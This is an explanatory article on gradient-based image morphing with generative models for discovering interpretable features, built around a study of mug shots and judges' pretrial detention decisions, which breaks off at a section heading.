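# Morphing images along a classifier's gradient to discover human-interpretable features

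## Predictors, gradients and generative models

Morphing along a classifier's gradient is a method for finding which visual patterns a predictive model relies on and describing them in words. It combines a model that predicts an outcome from an image with a generative model that produces realistic images of the same kind. Researchers use both to alter an image in small steps, so that the prediction rises or falls while the image stays realistic, and then ask people what has changed.

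Such a method is needed whenever a model learns from raw pixels. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), give the example of a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, whose model predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays contained a signal of pain that medicine had no name for, and the study could not isolate it. A researcher can at least read the coefficients of a regression on named variables, but a modern image model has millions of parameters, which attach to individual pixels. Knowing that one pixel near the left edge has a positive weight doesn't show which feature of the knee predicts pain.

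### The predictor and its gradient

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 786,432 numbers in all. A predictor, m(x), is a trained model that takes x and returns the estimated probability of some outcome y, where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A predictor whose outcome is a category, such as cat or dog, is usually called a classifier.

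To train a model, researchers repeatedly show it many images with known outcomes and adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. The standard design for images is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which the early layers respond to edges and corners and the later ones respond to larger shapes built from them. After training, researchers measure the model's accuracy on images they kept out of training, because a large model can fit chance patterns that exist only in its training set.

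The gradient of the predictor at an image x is the list of its partial derivatives:

∇m(x) = (∂m/∂x₁, ∂m/∂x₂, …, ∂m/∂xₖ)

Each entry gives the rate at which the prediction changes when one pixel value rises and all the others stay put. Taken as a whole, the list is a direction: the one in which the prediction rises fastest per unit of distance. This follows from the approximation for a short step of length α in a direction d (of unit length),

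m(x + αd) ≈ m(x) + α ∇m(x)·d

whose right-hand side is largest when d points along the gradient. In a linear predictor with two inputs, m = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the gradient is simply (β₁, β₂), and if β₂ is zero the quickest way to raise the prediction is to change x₁ alone. In a neural network the gradient differs from image to image, since the effect of one pixel depends on the pixels around it.

A computer can calculate this gradient exactly, even for an opaque model, and an established technique called a saliency map displays it by highlighting the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. For a cat detector, the map might highlight the whiskers, but it wouldn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the model more likely to predict a cat. Ludwig and Mullainathan also tried a saliency map on a model that predicts age from a photograph of a face, and it highlighted almost everything,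 because age shows in almost every part of a face. People need to see how the image would have to change to alter the prediction, which means producing the changed image.

### The space of images and the image manifold

Every possible list of 786,432 numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nearly all of these points, viewed as images, look like television static. Realistic images of the kind under study, such as frontal photographs of faces, occupy a tiny part of the space, called the image manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that may curve but looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth. The term suits images because a face can change gradually, with the hair growing longer or the jaw wider, while remaining a face.

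Because the manifold is curved, averaging two portraits pixel by pixel produces a double exposure with four faint eyes, not a third person's face. For the same reason, a simple linear summary of the images does not help much. Ludwig and Mullainathan looked at "eigenfaces", the basic patterns whose weighted sums best approximate a set of portraits. The top nine accounted for 62% of the variation in their photographs but offered little insight into their research question. A step straight along the gradient usually leaves the manifold too, changing the prediction but producing a picture that no longer looks like a face, so a model of the manifold is needed to stay on it.

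### Generative models

Ludwig and Mullainathan's model of the manifold is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, takes a short list of random numbers z, called a code, and returns an image G(z). The discriminator, C, takes an image and returns the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set and not a product of the generator. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on a single quantity:

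min over G, max over C: E[log C(x)] + E[log(1 − C(G(z)))]

Here E stands for an average, over real photographs x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. The quantity is large when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real photographs and low ones to synthetic images, so each adjustment of C raises it. Each adjustment of G lowers it by making synthetic images harder to tell from real ones. If training worked perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than guess, and the generator would produce only images that lie on the manifold. Training requires only a large set of real photographs, which nobody has to label as realistic or unrealistic.

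The latent space is the space of all codes z. It has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, typically a few hundred, and almost every point in it yields a plausible image, so moving through latent space means moving along the manifold. For the method to work, neighbouring codes must also yield faces that look alike to people. Otherwise a small move meant to raise the prediction would also change many irrelevant features. A GAN is specific to its training images. One trained on police photographs will not produce a celebrity portrait, and a variation that it failed to learn is unlikely to appear in any morph.

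Other generative models can replace the GAN. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. A variational autoencoder can also generate new images at random, and is a common choice for keeping altered images on the manifold, according to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so repeating this step many times turns pure noise into a realistic image. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses flow matching, a closely related method.

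### Mug shots and judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan applied the method to judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. In the United States, a judge decides within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait typically lasts two to four months. By law, the judge should base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a new offence.

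The two economists downloaded 81,166 arrest records from 2017 to 2020, with the mug shots the county sheriff posts online, and linked them to court decisions and criminal histories. The photographs show each person from the shoulders up against a grey background. After discarding unusable cases, they divided the rest by person into three sets, so that nobody's face appeared in more than one: 22,696 cases for training, 9,604 for validation, and 19,009 in a "lock-box". They opened the lock-box only after the journal had accepted the article. The article's main results come from the validation set, and the lock-box results were qualitatively similar. Of the defendants in the training and validation sets, 78.7% are men and 69.4% are Black.

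The outcome y is 1 for detention, which happened in 23.3% of the validation cases. Release means the defendant left without bail or posted it within three days. So y depends partly on what the judge decided and partly on whether the defendant could pay bail, even when this outcome is called the "judge's decision."

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a convolutional neural network whose only input was the mug shot. This network, the m(x) they set out to interpret, predicts what judges do. They do not claim that a face predicts what a defendant will do, an idea they attribute to the discredited field of phrenology. They also trained a separate model on the written record (current charge, prior convictions, age and gender) and combined the two into a third predictor.

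### How accurate the predictor is

The face-only predictor has an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.625. This means that a randomly chosen detained defendant has a 62.5% chance of having a higher prediction than a randomly chosen released defendant. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering would give 1.

Its R² is 0.0331. R² measures how much of the variation in an outcome a set of predictions accounts for:

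R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

In this formula, ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i and ȳ is the average outcome. Guessing 23.3% for every defendant gives an R² of zero, and using the face reduces that guess's squared error by about 3.3%. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, whereas R² also depends on how far apart they are. Ludwig and Mullainathan computed their R² by regressing the decisions on the predictions, which first rescales the predictions. The rescaling was needed because, in the validation data, a prediction ten percentage points higher went with a detention rate only about seven points higher.

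These scores are low for image classification, where a model can tell cats from dogs with an AUC of about 0.99. Judges' decisions are harder to predict from a picture because they depend mostly on information it doesn't show, such as the charge, the defendant's record, the police account and what the lawyers say. Judges are also inconsistent; earlier studies found that their decisions shift with the weather and with the results of their favourite football team. Even the combined predictor, which uses the written record as well as the face, reaches only 0.780.

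A predictor can have a low AUC and R² even when risk differs widely between people. If half of all defendants had a true detention risk of 13% and the other half 33%, a predictor that identified the two groups without error would be the best possible. Its AUC would still be 0.64 and its R² below 0.06, because individual outcomes would remain partly random. The real predictor separates defendants about as sharply, with detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of its predictions differing by 20.4 percentage points. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences is 4.8 points.

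The claim that the face carries up to half of the predictable variation turns on the word "predictable". The yardstick is the combined predictor, and the size of the share depends on the measure:

| Measure | Face only | Face and written record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC above chance | 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.780 − 0.5 = 0.280 | 44.6% |
| R² | 0.03 | 0.11 | 27.3% |

"A quarter to nearly a half" is the fairer summary of the face's share of the predictive power, and the face still accounts for only about 3% of all the variation in decisions. The share of predictive power also reflects how well the face predicts decisions alone, which is more than it adds to the written record, because a mug shot reveals gender and approximate age and the record contains both. Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?*, a summary for general readers, turns this into the claim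 that as much as 45 percent of the predictive power came from the mug shot even when the model had other inputs. That wording suggests that the mug shot's contribution doesn't overlap with that of the other inputs, which the calculation does not establish.

Even so, the predictor relies on more than the facial characteristics that earlier research had linked to such decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan combined those characteristics (age, gender, race, skin tone, and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and got an R² of 0.0162, about half of what the predictor achieves from the pixels. The method is meant to reveal what accounts for the other half.

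### The procedure in outline

1. Predict: train m(x) on images with known outcomes and confirm its accuracy on images kept out of training.
2. Model the images: train a generative model on images of the same kind.
3. Morph: start from a synthetic image and move through latent space until the prediction is clearly higher or lower, which yields a counterfactual pair, two realistic images that are otherwise as alike as possible.
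4. Name: show many such pairs to people outside the research team and ask them to describe the difference.
5. Check: have other people rate real images for the named feature, and test whether their ratings go along with the predictions and with the actual outcomes.
6. Repeat: hold the named feature fixed, make new pairs, and ask again.

In the Mecklenburg study, two rounds of this produced two features, how well-groomed a defendant looks and how heavy the face is.

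The procedure builds on computer science research on generative counterfactual explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) credits Joshi and colleagues (2018) and Samangouei and colleagues (2018) with techniques for tracing a path through latent space from an image across a classifier's decision boundary. Ludwig and Mullainathan identify a 2019 study by Miller and colleagues as their closest predecessor. It morphed electrocardiogram recordings in a similar way but did not ask anyone to name what had changed.

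## What counts as a counterfactual pair

People who compare two images describe whatever differs between them, relevant or not. The morphing step therefore has to produce images that differ in the prediction and in as little else as possible. Ludwig and Mullainathan turn this aim into a formal definition. It starts from a random realistic image x₀ and two thresholds for the prediction, a lower one L and an upper one U:

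x− = arg min { ‖x − x₀‖ : m(x) ≤ L and p(x) > 0 }

x+ = arg min { ‖x − x₀‖ : m(x) ≥ U and p(x) > 0 }

"Arg min" means the image that minimizes ‖x − x₀‖, the distance from the starting image, while meeting the conditions after the colon. The function p(x) is the probability density of images of the kind studied, which is positive for realistic images and zero for all others. So x+ is the closest realistic image with a prediction of at least U, and x− is the closest with a prediction of at most L.

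For the mug shots, L is 0.10 and U is 0.35, values in the bottom and top tenths of the predictions. The pair illustrated in the article runs from 0.13 to 0.41, so its low-risk face is slightly above the stated limit of L.

Both distances are measured from x₀, not between the two images, so the upward change need not be the reverse of the downward change. For example, the high-risk face might gain a rough beard while the low-risk face becomes rounder, and a viewer comparing the two would see both differences at once. Some of the article's captions describe a simpler pair, a random face next to the same face morphed towards higher risk.

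Computer scientists usually define a counterfactual with a single threshold. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the closest point on the image manifold at which the classifier's decision flips. That definition works for cats and dogs, but it would not work for the mug shots, because a rule that predicts detention above 50% would predict release for both defendants, whose predicted probabilities of detention are 0.10 and 0.35.

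*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older formula by Wachter and colleagues that has no threshold. The formula minimises the distance plus λ times a penalty for missing the desired prediction. A small λ can leave the prediction almost unchanged, and a large λ can move the image far from the original.

### Measuring the change in prediction

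*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists validity, closeness and realism as the commonly recognised requirements, but calls any numerical assessment of them arguably very subjective. Validity means that the prediction has changed. Its usual measure is the flip rate, the share of attempted images whose classification flipped. With two thresholds, L and U, the equivalent is the share of starting images from which the search reaches both.

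The flip rate matters when judging the other two requirements because researchers often compute those scores only on the successful images. A method that fails on difficult images can therefore still score well. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) recomputed the images of an earlier method, DiVE, whose flip rate was unpublished, and found a rate of 44.6% for "smile", compared with 97.6% for the newer method. A high flip rate is not enough, since it also counts adversarial examples, in which people see no meaningful change.

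### Measuring closeness

The simplest measure of the difference between two images adds up the absolute or squared differences between their pixels. It corresponds poorly to what people see. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values but leaves the picture looking the same. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) recommends a perceptual distance called LPIPS as a better match for human vision. LPIPS feeds both images through a network already trained on images and compares the network's internal responses patch by patch.

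Bender and colleagues object to minimising distance in the first place. Take a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint change to many unrelated pixels may be the shortest way across, but a decisive change to the mouth would tell a viewer more. They prefer sparsity, a large change in few meaningful properties. Their measure uses 40 facial attributes, such as "blond", which a separate network scores before and after the change:

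sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change in any attribute)

The sparsity is 0.9 if one attribute changes by 1 and each of the other 39 by 0.1, and 0 if all 40 change equally. This measure suits the aim of producing pairs that people can describe, but it requires a list of attributes in advance. If a pair differed only in a property missing from the list, the measure would not count that difference, even though a search for new features is meant to find such pairs.

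### Measuring realism

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image network, Inception-V3, turns every image into a list of features. The FID then compares the two sets' averages, μ, and their covariance matrices, Σ, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) gives the formula, with r for real and g for generated:

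FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

(The subscript 9 stands for g.) Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A score of zero means the sets match in both respects, but it does not guarantee that any particular image looks real.

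FID scores for edited photographs are also misleadingly good, because most of the photographs' pixels come straight from the originals in the comparison set. A variant called sFID, described in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), avoids this by splitting both sets in two, comparing each half of the originals with counterfactuals made from the other half, and averaging the two results.

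Ludwig and Mullainathan's generator has an FID of 1.71 on male defendants. The same type of generator scores a worse 2.84 on a set of 70,000 varied portraits, but mug shots are easier to reproduce because they vary less. About 78% of the generator's images lie close to some real mug shot, but only 57% of the real mug shots lie close to some generated image, so the generator reproduces part of the range of real faces poorly or not at all. All of these figures describe the generator's random output and don't measure how realistic the morphed faces are.

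The measures can give very different results, as Zaher and colleagues found in tests on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The tests included REVISE, an earlier method that penalises pixel distance; RSGD, from *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*; and PCG, their own method.

| Measure | REVISE | RSGD | PCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (higher is better) | 98% | 96% | 95% |
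| Pixel distance (lower is better) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Perceptual distance, LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| FID (lower is better) | 18.5 | 12.9 | 8.3 |

REVISE has the best flip rate and pixel distance but the worst perceptual distance and FID. The comparison somewhat favours PCG, because PCG minimises its own perceptual distance and REVISE was designed for tabular data, not photographs. Even so, flip rate and pixel distance together cannot establish that a pair is useful to a viewer.

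### Matched photographs and blends

A researcher could skip the generator and pair real photographs, which are already realistic, such as those of a detained and a released defendant of the same gender, race and age group. But matching removes only the differences the researcher thought to match on, and two real faces also differ in features such as expression, hair, jaw and lighting. When shown such pairs, people in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study correctly guessed which defendant the judge had detained only 51.4% of the time.

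Latent codes allow a closer match. In *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021) worked with 30,000 celebrity photographs in which the men are on average older and darker-skinned than the women. They computed a latent code for each photograph and looked for the nearest code from a face of the other perceived gender. This rule closely resembles the definition of x+, except that it uses a label instead of the prediction and considers only existing photographs. The closeness of a match is therefore limited by the collection, whereas a generator can create a face that the collection lacks. Singh and colleagues wanted real photographs because they were testing face recognition, and editing a face can change whose face it appears to be.

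A blend between two faces can also be realistic if it follows a suitable path through latent space. But both ends are fixed from the start, so everything that distinguishes the two people changes along the way. PCG starts with a blend like this, for example from a cat to an arbitrary dog. It then repeatedly moves the dog end back toward the cat, to the nearest point that the classifier still labels "dog". The result is a counterfactual because this second stage removes differences that aren't needed to change the label.

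### Saliency maps and causal counterfactuals

Ludwig and Mullainathan's saliency map for age highlighted almost the whole face. It shows the size of each pixel's effect, but not whether the pixel should become lighter or darker. Adding the direction would not help much. Greying makes dark hair lighter, but a wrinkle makes a line of skin darker, and whether a dark pixel on the forehead belongs to a wrinkle depends on the pixels around it. A viewer would have to combine hundreds of thousands of sensitivities to arrive at "wrinkles and grey hair". An age-morphed pair shows the combined change directly, and viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time.

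A causal counterfactual, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is used to answer a different question, namely what would have happened if one attribute had been different. Answering it requires a model of what causes what and takes three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened (abduction), set the attribute to a new value (action), and work out the consequences (prediction). Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) apply these steps to face classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. They ask, for example, how likely a face that the classifier labels attractive would be to lose that label if the person were balder.

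Their procedure starts from a named attribute and finds its effect on the output, whereas a counterfactual pair starts from a change in the output and leaves people to name the attribute. The pair shows only which face the predictor would give a higher risk. Separate causal tests are needed to determine whether a judge would have treated the defendant differently.

### Why such pairs should reduce spurious hypotheses

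Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that people who look at morphed pairs will name fewer patterns that exist only by chance. They begin with a toy example in which each case has k yes-or-no features, all easy to name, and every combination is equally common. The outcome depends on the first feature alone. Two random cases differ on k/2 features on average. If the cases have opposite outcomes, they must differ on the first feature, which raises the average to (k + 1)/2. With 101 features, that is an average of 51 differences, of which 50 are irrelevant.

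More pairs quickly rule out the false leads. An irrelevant feature that differed in the first pair has only a one-in-four chance of differing in the same direction in the next, so the 50 false leads shrink to about 12 after two pairs, 3 after three, and fewer than one after four. Even with a million features, eleven pairs would be enough for someone who could keep track of them all.

Real pairs are harder to learn from because outcomes are noisy. The mug-shot predictor ranks the detained defendant above the released one in only 62.5% of opposite-outcome pairs, so the chance that it ranks five such pairs correctly in a row is below 10%. Someone looking for a difference that holds in every real pair would therefore usually reject the pattern the predictor uses.

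The argument for morphing rests on several premises. People form hypotheses by looking for a difference that holds across the pairs they see, and they can take in only a few pairs. In a few real pairs, many irrelevant differences hold by chance. The predictor was trained on thousands of cases and still works on new ones, so a difference in its predictions is less subject to chance than a difference between two individual outcomes. This premise depends on how accurate the predictor is on images kept out of training. Finally, the two images in a morphed pair are as close as possible, so they have few irrelevant differences. In the toy case, the closest image with the opposite prediction differs only in the first feature, so a single pair is enough to identify that feature. With faces, whether this last premise holds depends on the generator and the measure of distance.

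### Proposition 1

Ludwig and Mullainathan state the argument as a theorem. A hypothesis h, such as "looks unkempt", fits a pair if the high image scores higher on it than the low image. A hypothesis is plausible if it correlates with the outcome in new data. The theorem compares two groups of people, who each see n pairs. Those who see real pairs name a true hypothesis with probability α, which stands for their intuition, and otherwise pick at random among the false hypotheses that fit all their pairs. Those who see morphed pairs pick at random among all the hypotheses, true or false, that fit. The assumptions are:

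- n is small;
- true hypotheses are rare among the hypotheses people could name, and α is higher than the success rate of picking blindly;
- all false hypotheses are equally likely to fit a given pair, and for morphed pairs this probability, ξ, is below a certain bound;
- hypotheses fit a pair independently of one another.

Under these assumptions, morphing produces plausible hypotheses at least as often as real pairs do, and repeating it leads to the same hypothesis at least as often. Both procedures produce only comprehensible hypotheses because people name them.

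The core of the proof is short. A false hypothesis fits all n morphed pairs with probability ξⁿ. If there are K false hypotheses and they fit independently, the probability that none survives is (1 − ξⁿ)ᴷ, and in that case only true ones remain to choose from. Morphing therefore does at least as well whenever

(1 − ξⁿ)ᴷ ≥ α

Suppose there are 1,000 false hypotheses and intuition succeeds 10% of the time. With ten pairs, ξ can be as high as 54%. With one pair, it must be below about 0.2%. (The published sketch of the proof treats ξⁿ as smaller than ξᴺ for an N larger than n, which is the wrong way round. Requiring ξ ≤ 1 − α^(1/K) repairs it.)

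The result depends partly on how viewers of real pairs are modeled. In the model, they succeed with probability α however many pairs they see, while viewers of morphs improve with every pair. If viewers of real pairs also chose at random among all the hypotheses that fit, their success rate would rise with n too. The theorem therefore shows that morphing can beat a fixed level of intuition, which is a weaker claim than beating a careful study of real cases.

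### Do hypotheses fit independently?

Facial attributes do not vary independently. Age, skin tone and gender were correlated in Singh and colleagues' photographs, and *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier work that counterfactual methods change correlated attributes together. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that even the faces they morphed specifically for grooming or heaviness changed in other respects.

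Even if the false hypotheses are correlated, the probability that at least one of them survives is at most Kξⁿ, so morphing still does at least as well if 1 − Kξⁿ ≥ α. In the example with ten pairs, allowing for correlation lowers the limit on ξ only from 54% to 50%.

A link between a false hypothesis and the true one is far more serious. Suppose the predictor responds to grooming, and the generator adds a slight smile whenever it makes a face better groomed. Grooming fits every pair, so smiling does too. This breaks the assumption that all false hypotheses fit equally rarely. Viewers can't tell the two hypotheses apart however many pairs they see, and those who guess between them will be wrong half the time. Real photographs have an advantage here because some well-groomed people don't smile.

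Correlation between features also undermines the proof's treatment of "plausible" and "true" as the same thing. This works in the toy case, where the features are unrelated. But if well-groomed defendants in real mug shots also tend to smile, smiling will correlate with release and so count as plausible, but it would be false if neither the predictor nor the judge uses it.

### Hard cases

Some features, such as skin colour, involve so many pixels that even a slight change in them produces a large pixel-based distance. The closest counterfactual image may therefore differ in some small local detail instead, even if the predictor responds more strongly to skin colour. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* suggests a similar contrast between "smile", for which the classifier's gradients are concentrated in one area, and "young", for which they are spread out, but offers it as a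 hypothesis that still needs systematic study.

The number of pixels a feature covers can only partly explain Bender and colleagues' results. ACE, a method that penalises pixel changes, flipped 99% of images for "smiling" but 51% for "blond", which covers far more pixels. Their own method has similar penalties, yet it flipped more images for "blond" (91%) than for "smiling" (81%).

Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the same change may make one face more attractive and another less so. The definition allows for this because each pair has its own starting image, and "attractive" fits as long as attractiveness rises, whichever pixels change. The viewer then has to recognise a property that looks different in every pair.

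It is harder still if the predictor itself responds differently from face to face. Imagine that a beard raises the predicted risk of young men and lowers that of older men. Beards would appear on the high-risk side of some pairs and the low-risk side of others, and a viewer looking for one consistent difference would give up on them. Ludwig and Mullainathan's model writes the outcome as a sum,

f(x) = φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φⱼ(x) + Δ(x)

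in which each φ is a feature people can understand and Δ is everything else. The combination of beard and age counts as a φ only if someone can put it into words as a single feature. Otherwise it stays in Δ, where the pairs may display it perfectly well and nobody will be able to say what it is.

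## Following the gradient while keeping the image realistic

A counterfactual pair consists of the nearest realistic images whose predictions reach L or U, but this definition gives no way to find them. Trying every realistic face is impossible, so researchers start from one face and use the predictor's gradient to change it step by step. They apply the gradient to the code z because applying it to the pixels goes wrong.

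### Why a step on the pixels fails

The simplest procedure adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image,

x_new = x + η∇m(x)

where η is the step size, and repeats this until the prediction is high enough. Each step treats the pixels as if they could vary independently, which in a photograph they can't. The steps therefore soon leave the image manifold. Ludwig and Mullainathan show a synthetic face that such steps, taken to raise its predicted age, have spoiled.

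The smallest change that alters a prediction often takes the data point off the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a data point that can cross a classifier's decision boundary by two paths. The shorter path ends outside the manifold, while a slightly longer one follows it. A search for the smallest change will take the shorter path unless something rules it out.

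The new image may also look just like the old one even though its prediction has changed greatly, which makes it an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are possible because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the predictor computes a score, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and then converts it to a probability p. Raising p from 13% to 41% takes an increase of 1.54 in the score. Now suppose each of a mug shot's 786,432 brightness values moves by one level on the usual scale of 256, a practically invisible change, in whichever direction raises the score. Each value then has to add only about two millionths of a point for the total to reach 1.54.

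Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, used pixel steps to try to turn one digit into another on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They had trained their classifier on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. They stopped when the classifier gave the new digit a probability of 99%, or after 500 steps. Many of their dozens of attempts failed to produce a convincing digit. A 5 that should have become a 1 turned into a noisy shape that resembled no digit. An earlier method by Schut and colleagues, which changes as few pixels as possible, did no better on the same 5. After 500 steps, the classifier still gave the image a probability of only around 0.00001 of being a 1.

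### Moving the code instead

Because the image is G(z), the prediction is also a function of the code, m(G(z)). How it responds to the code depends on the generator's Jacobian, J, a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each number in the code. The entry in row i and column j is ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, the rate at which pixel value i changes when code number j rises. For a small change δ in the code, the image becomes

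G(z + δ) ≈ G(z) + Jδ

Putting this change into the earlier approximation for the prediction gives

m(G(z + δ)) ≈ m(G(z)) + ∇m(G(z))·Jδ = m(G(z)) + (Jᵀ∇m(G(z)))·δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The list of numbers that multiplies δ is the gradient with respect to the code. This is the chain rule of calculus, and it leads to the latent step:

z_new = z + η Jᵀ∇m(G(z))

Each entry of Jᵀ∇m corresponds to one number in the code. It is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's effect on the prediction multiplied by how much that code number changes the pixel. The mug-shot generator's codes have 512 numbers, so Jᵀ∇m condenses 786,432 pixel sensitivities into 512 entries.

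To a first approximation, the latent step changes the image by ηJJᵀ∇m, which is a weighted sum of the columns of J. Each column is the change the generator makes to the image when one number in the code is adjusted. Any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to all the columns has no effect. This removes most fine noise, because a random pattern of pixel changes has, on average, only 1/1,536 of its squared length (512 out of 786,432) in directions the generator can produce.

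The full matrix J would have about 403 million entries, but software for training neural networks computes the product Jᵀ∇m without constructing J, using one forward and one backward pass through the generator and the predictor. The two economists also describe a cruder alternative, which generates faces near the current one and moves towards those whose predictions have changed most.

### The loop

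Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, present the procedure as a short algorithm. With the thresholds L and U, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting code z₀ and set z = z₀.
2. Generate the image x = G(z) and compute its prediction m(x).
3. If m(x) is at least U, stop. The current image is x+.
4. Otherwise, compute Jᵀ∇m(G(z)).
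5. Replace z with z + ηJᵀ∇m(G(z)) and return to step 2.

To make x−, return to z₀, subtract the gradient term instead of adding it, and stop when the prediction is at most L.

The mug-shot study starts from a random code z₀, so the starting faces belong to no real person. The economists set the truncation parameter to 0.5, a standard setting that keeps very unlikely codes out of the draw. As a result, the starting faces vary less than the faces of real defendants.

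Morphing a real photograph first requires inversion, which finds a code whose image matches the photograph. An autoencoder's encoder does this directly. For a GAN, researchers can train an encoder separately, or adjust a code step by step until G(z) resembles the photograph. Goldwasser and Hooker used step-by-step adjustment on photographs of celebrities, and a few of the reconstructions altered a person's profile, eyes or hair before any morphing. Viewers should compare such a morph with the reconstruction G(z₀), because its differences from the photograph also include inversion errors, which have nothing to do with the predictor.

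**Step size.** The gradient is reliable only near the current code, so a long step can overshoot and lower the prediction instead of raising it. The economists set η to 0.1, which they found small enough for every step to move the prediction in the right direction. A finished morph takes hundreds of steps. Goldwasser and Hooker use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size as it goes.

The loop returns an image only when the prediction reaches the threshold, which may never happen. It can get stuck at a local maximum, a code from which every small change lowers the prediction, while still far from the threshold. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest giving up after a large number of steps. In their tests on faces, they aimed for a probability of 0.75 if the starting image's probability was below 0.5, and for 0.25 otherwise.

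The loop doesn't measure the distance from the starting image. The result stays close to x₀ only because the search begins there and ends as soon as it reaches the threshold. Goldwasser and Hooker consider this an advantage because they have no penalty weight λ to tune. However, the loop may not find the nearest image that meets the threshold, which the formal definition requires.

The mug-shot generator needs one more precaution. It is a StyleGAN2, a widely used type of GAN, which the economists trained on 33,100 mug shots. Besides the code, a StyleGAN2 takes in random noise at many of its layers, with up to 512 × 512 values at the final layers. Adjusting all of these values freely would restore much of the freedom that made pixel steps fail, and could take the image off the manifold. The economists therefore keep the first eight noise layers fixed, because early noise can affect the face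 more. They adjust only the last seven, with steps a hundred times smaller than those for the code, and shrink the steps as the morph proceeds. So how closely a morph stays on the manifold depends on settings like these as well as on the generator.

### A three-pixel example

In a toy example, images have three pixels and are realistic exactly when x₂ = x₁ + x₃. The predictor is the score x₁ + 2x₃. A perfect generator is G(z) = (z₁, z₁ + z₂, z₂), because it produces all the realistic images and no others. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

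The starting code (1, 1) yields the image (1, 2, 1), which has a score of 3. The pixel gradient is (1, 0, 2) because the score does not depend on the middle pixel. A step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (1.1, 2, 1.2). This raises the score to 3.5, but under the rule the middle pixel should now be 2.3, so the image is no longer realistic.

The latent gradient has the entries

1·1 + 1·0 + 0·2 = 1 and 0·1 + 1·0 + 1·2 = 2

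A step of the same size changes the code to (1.1, 1.2) and the image to (1.1, 2.3, 1.2). The image has moved in the direction (1, 3, 2), so it still follows the rule because 3 = 1 + 2, and the score is again 3.5. The middle pixel has changed the most, even though the predictor ignores it, because in realistic images it equals the sum of its neighbours. Someone asked to describe the difference would probably mention that pixel first.

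The latent gradient gives the steepest rise in score per unit of distance in latent space. But viewers see images and not codes, so what matters to them is the rise per unit of image distance. Changing the code in the direction (0, 1), which leaves z₁ alone, does better on that measure:

| Direction | Change in the image | Keeps the rule? | Score gained per unit of latent distance | Score gained per unit of image distance |
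|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | (1, 0, 2) | No | – | 2.24 |
| Latent gradient (1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | Yes | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Latent direction (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Following the latent gradient raises the score by 1 + 2·2 = 5 over an image distance of √(1 + 9 + 4) = 3.74, or 1.34 per unit of distance. Moving along (0, 1) raises it by 2 over a distance of √2, or 1.41 per unit, which is the highest value any realistic change can achieve here. The latent gradient does worse because it raises z₁ and z₂ together, and both increase the middle pixel, which changes the image without raising the score.

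### Distance in latent space

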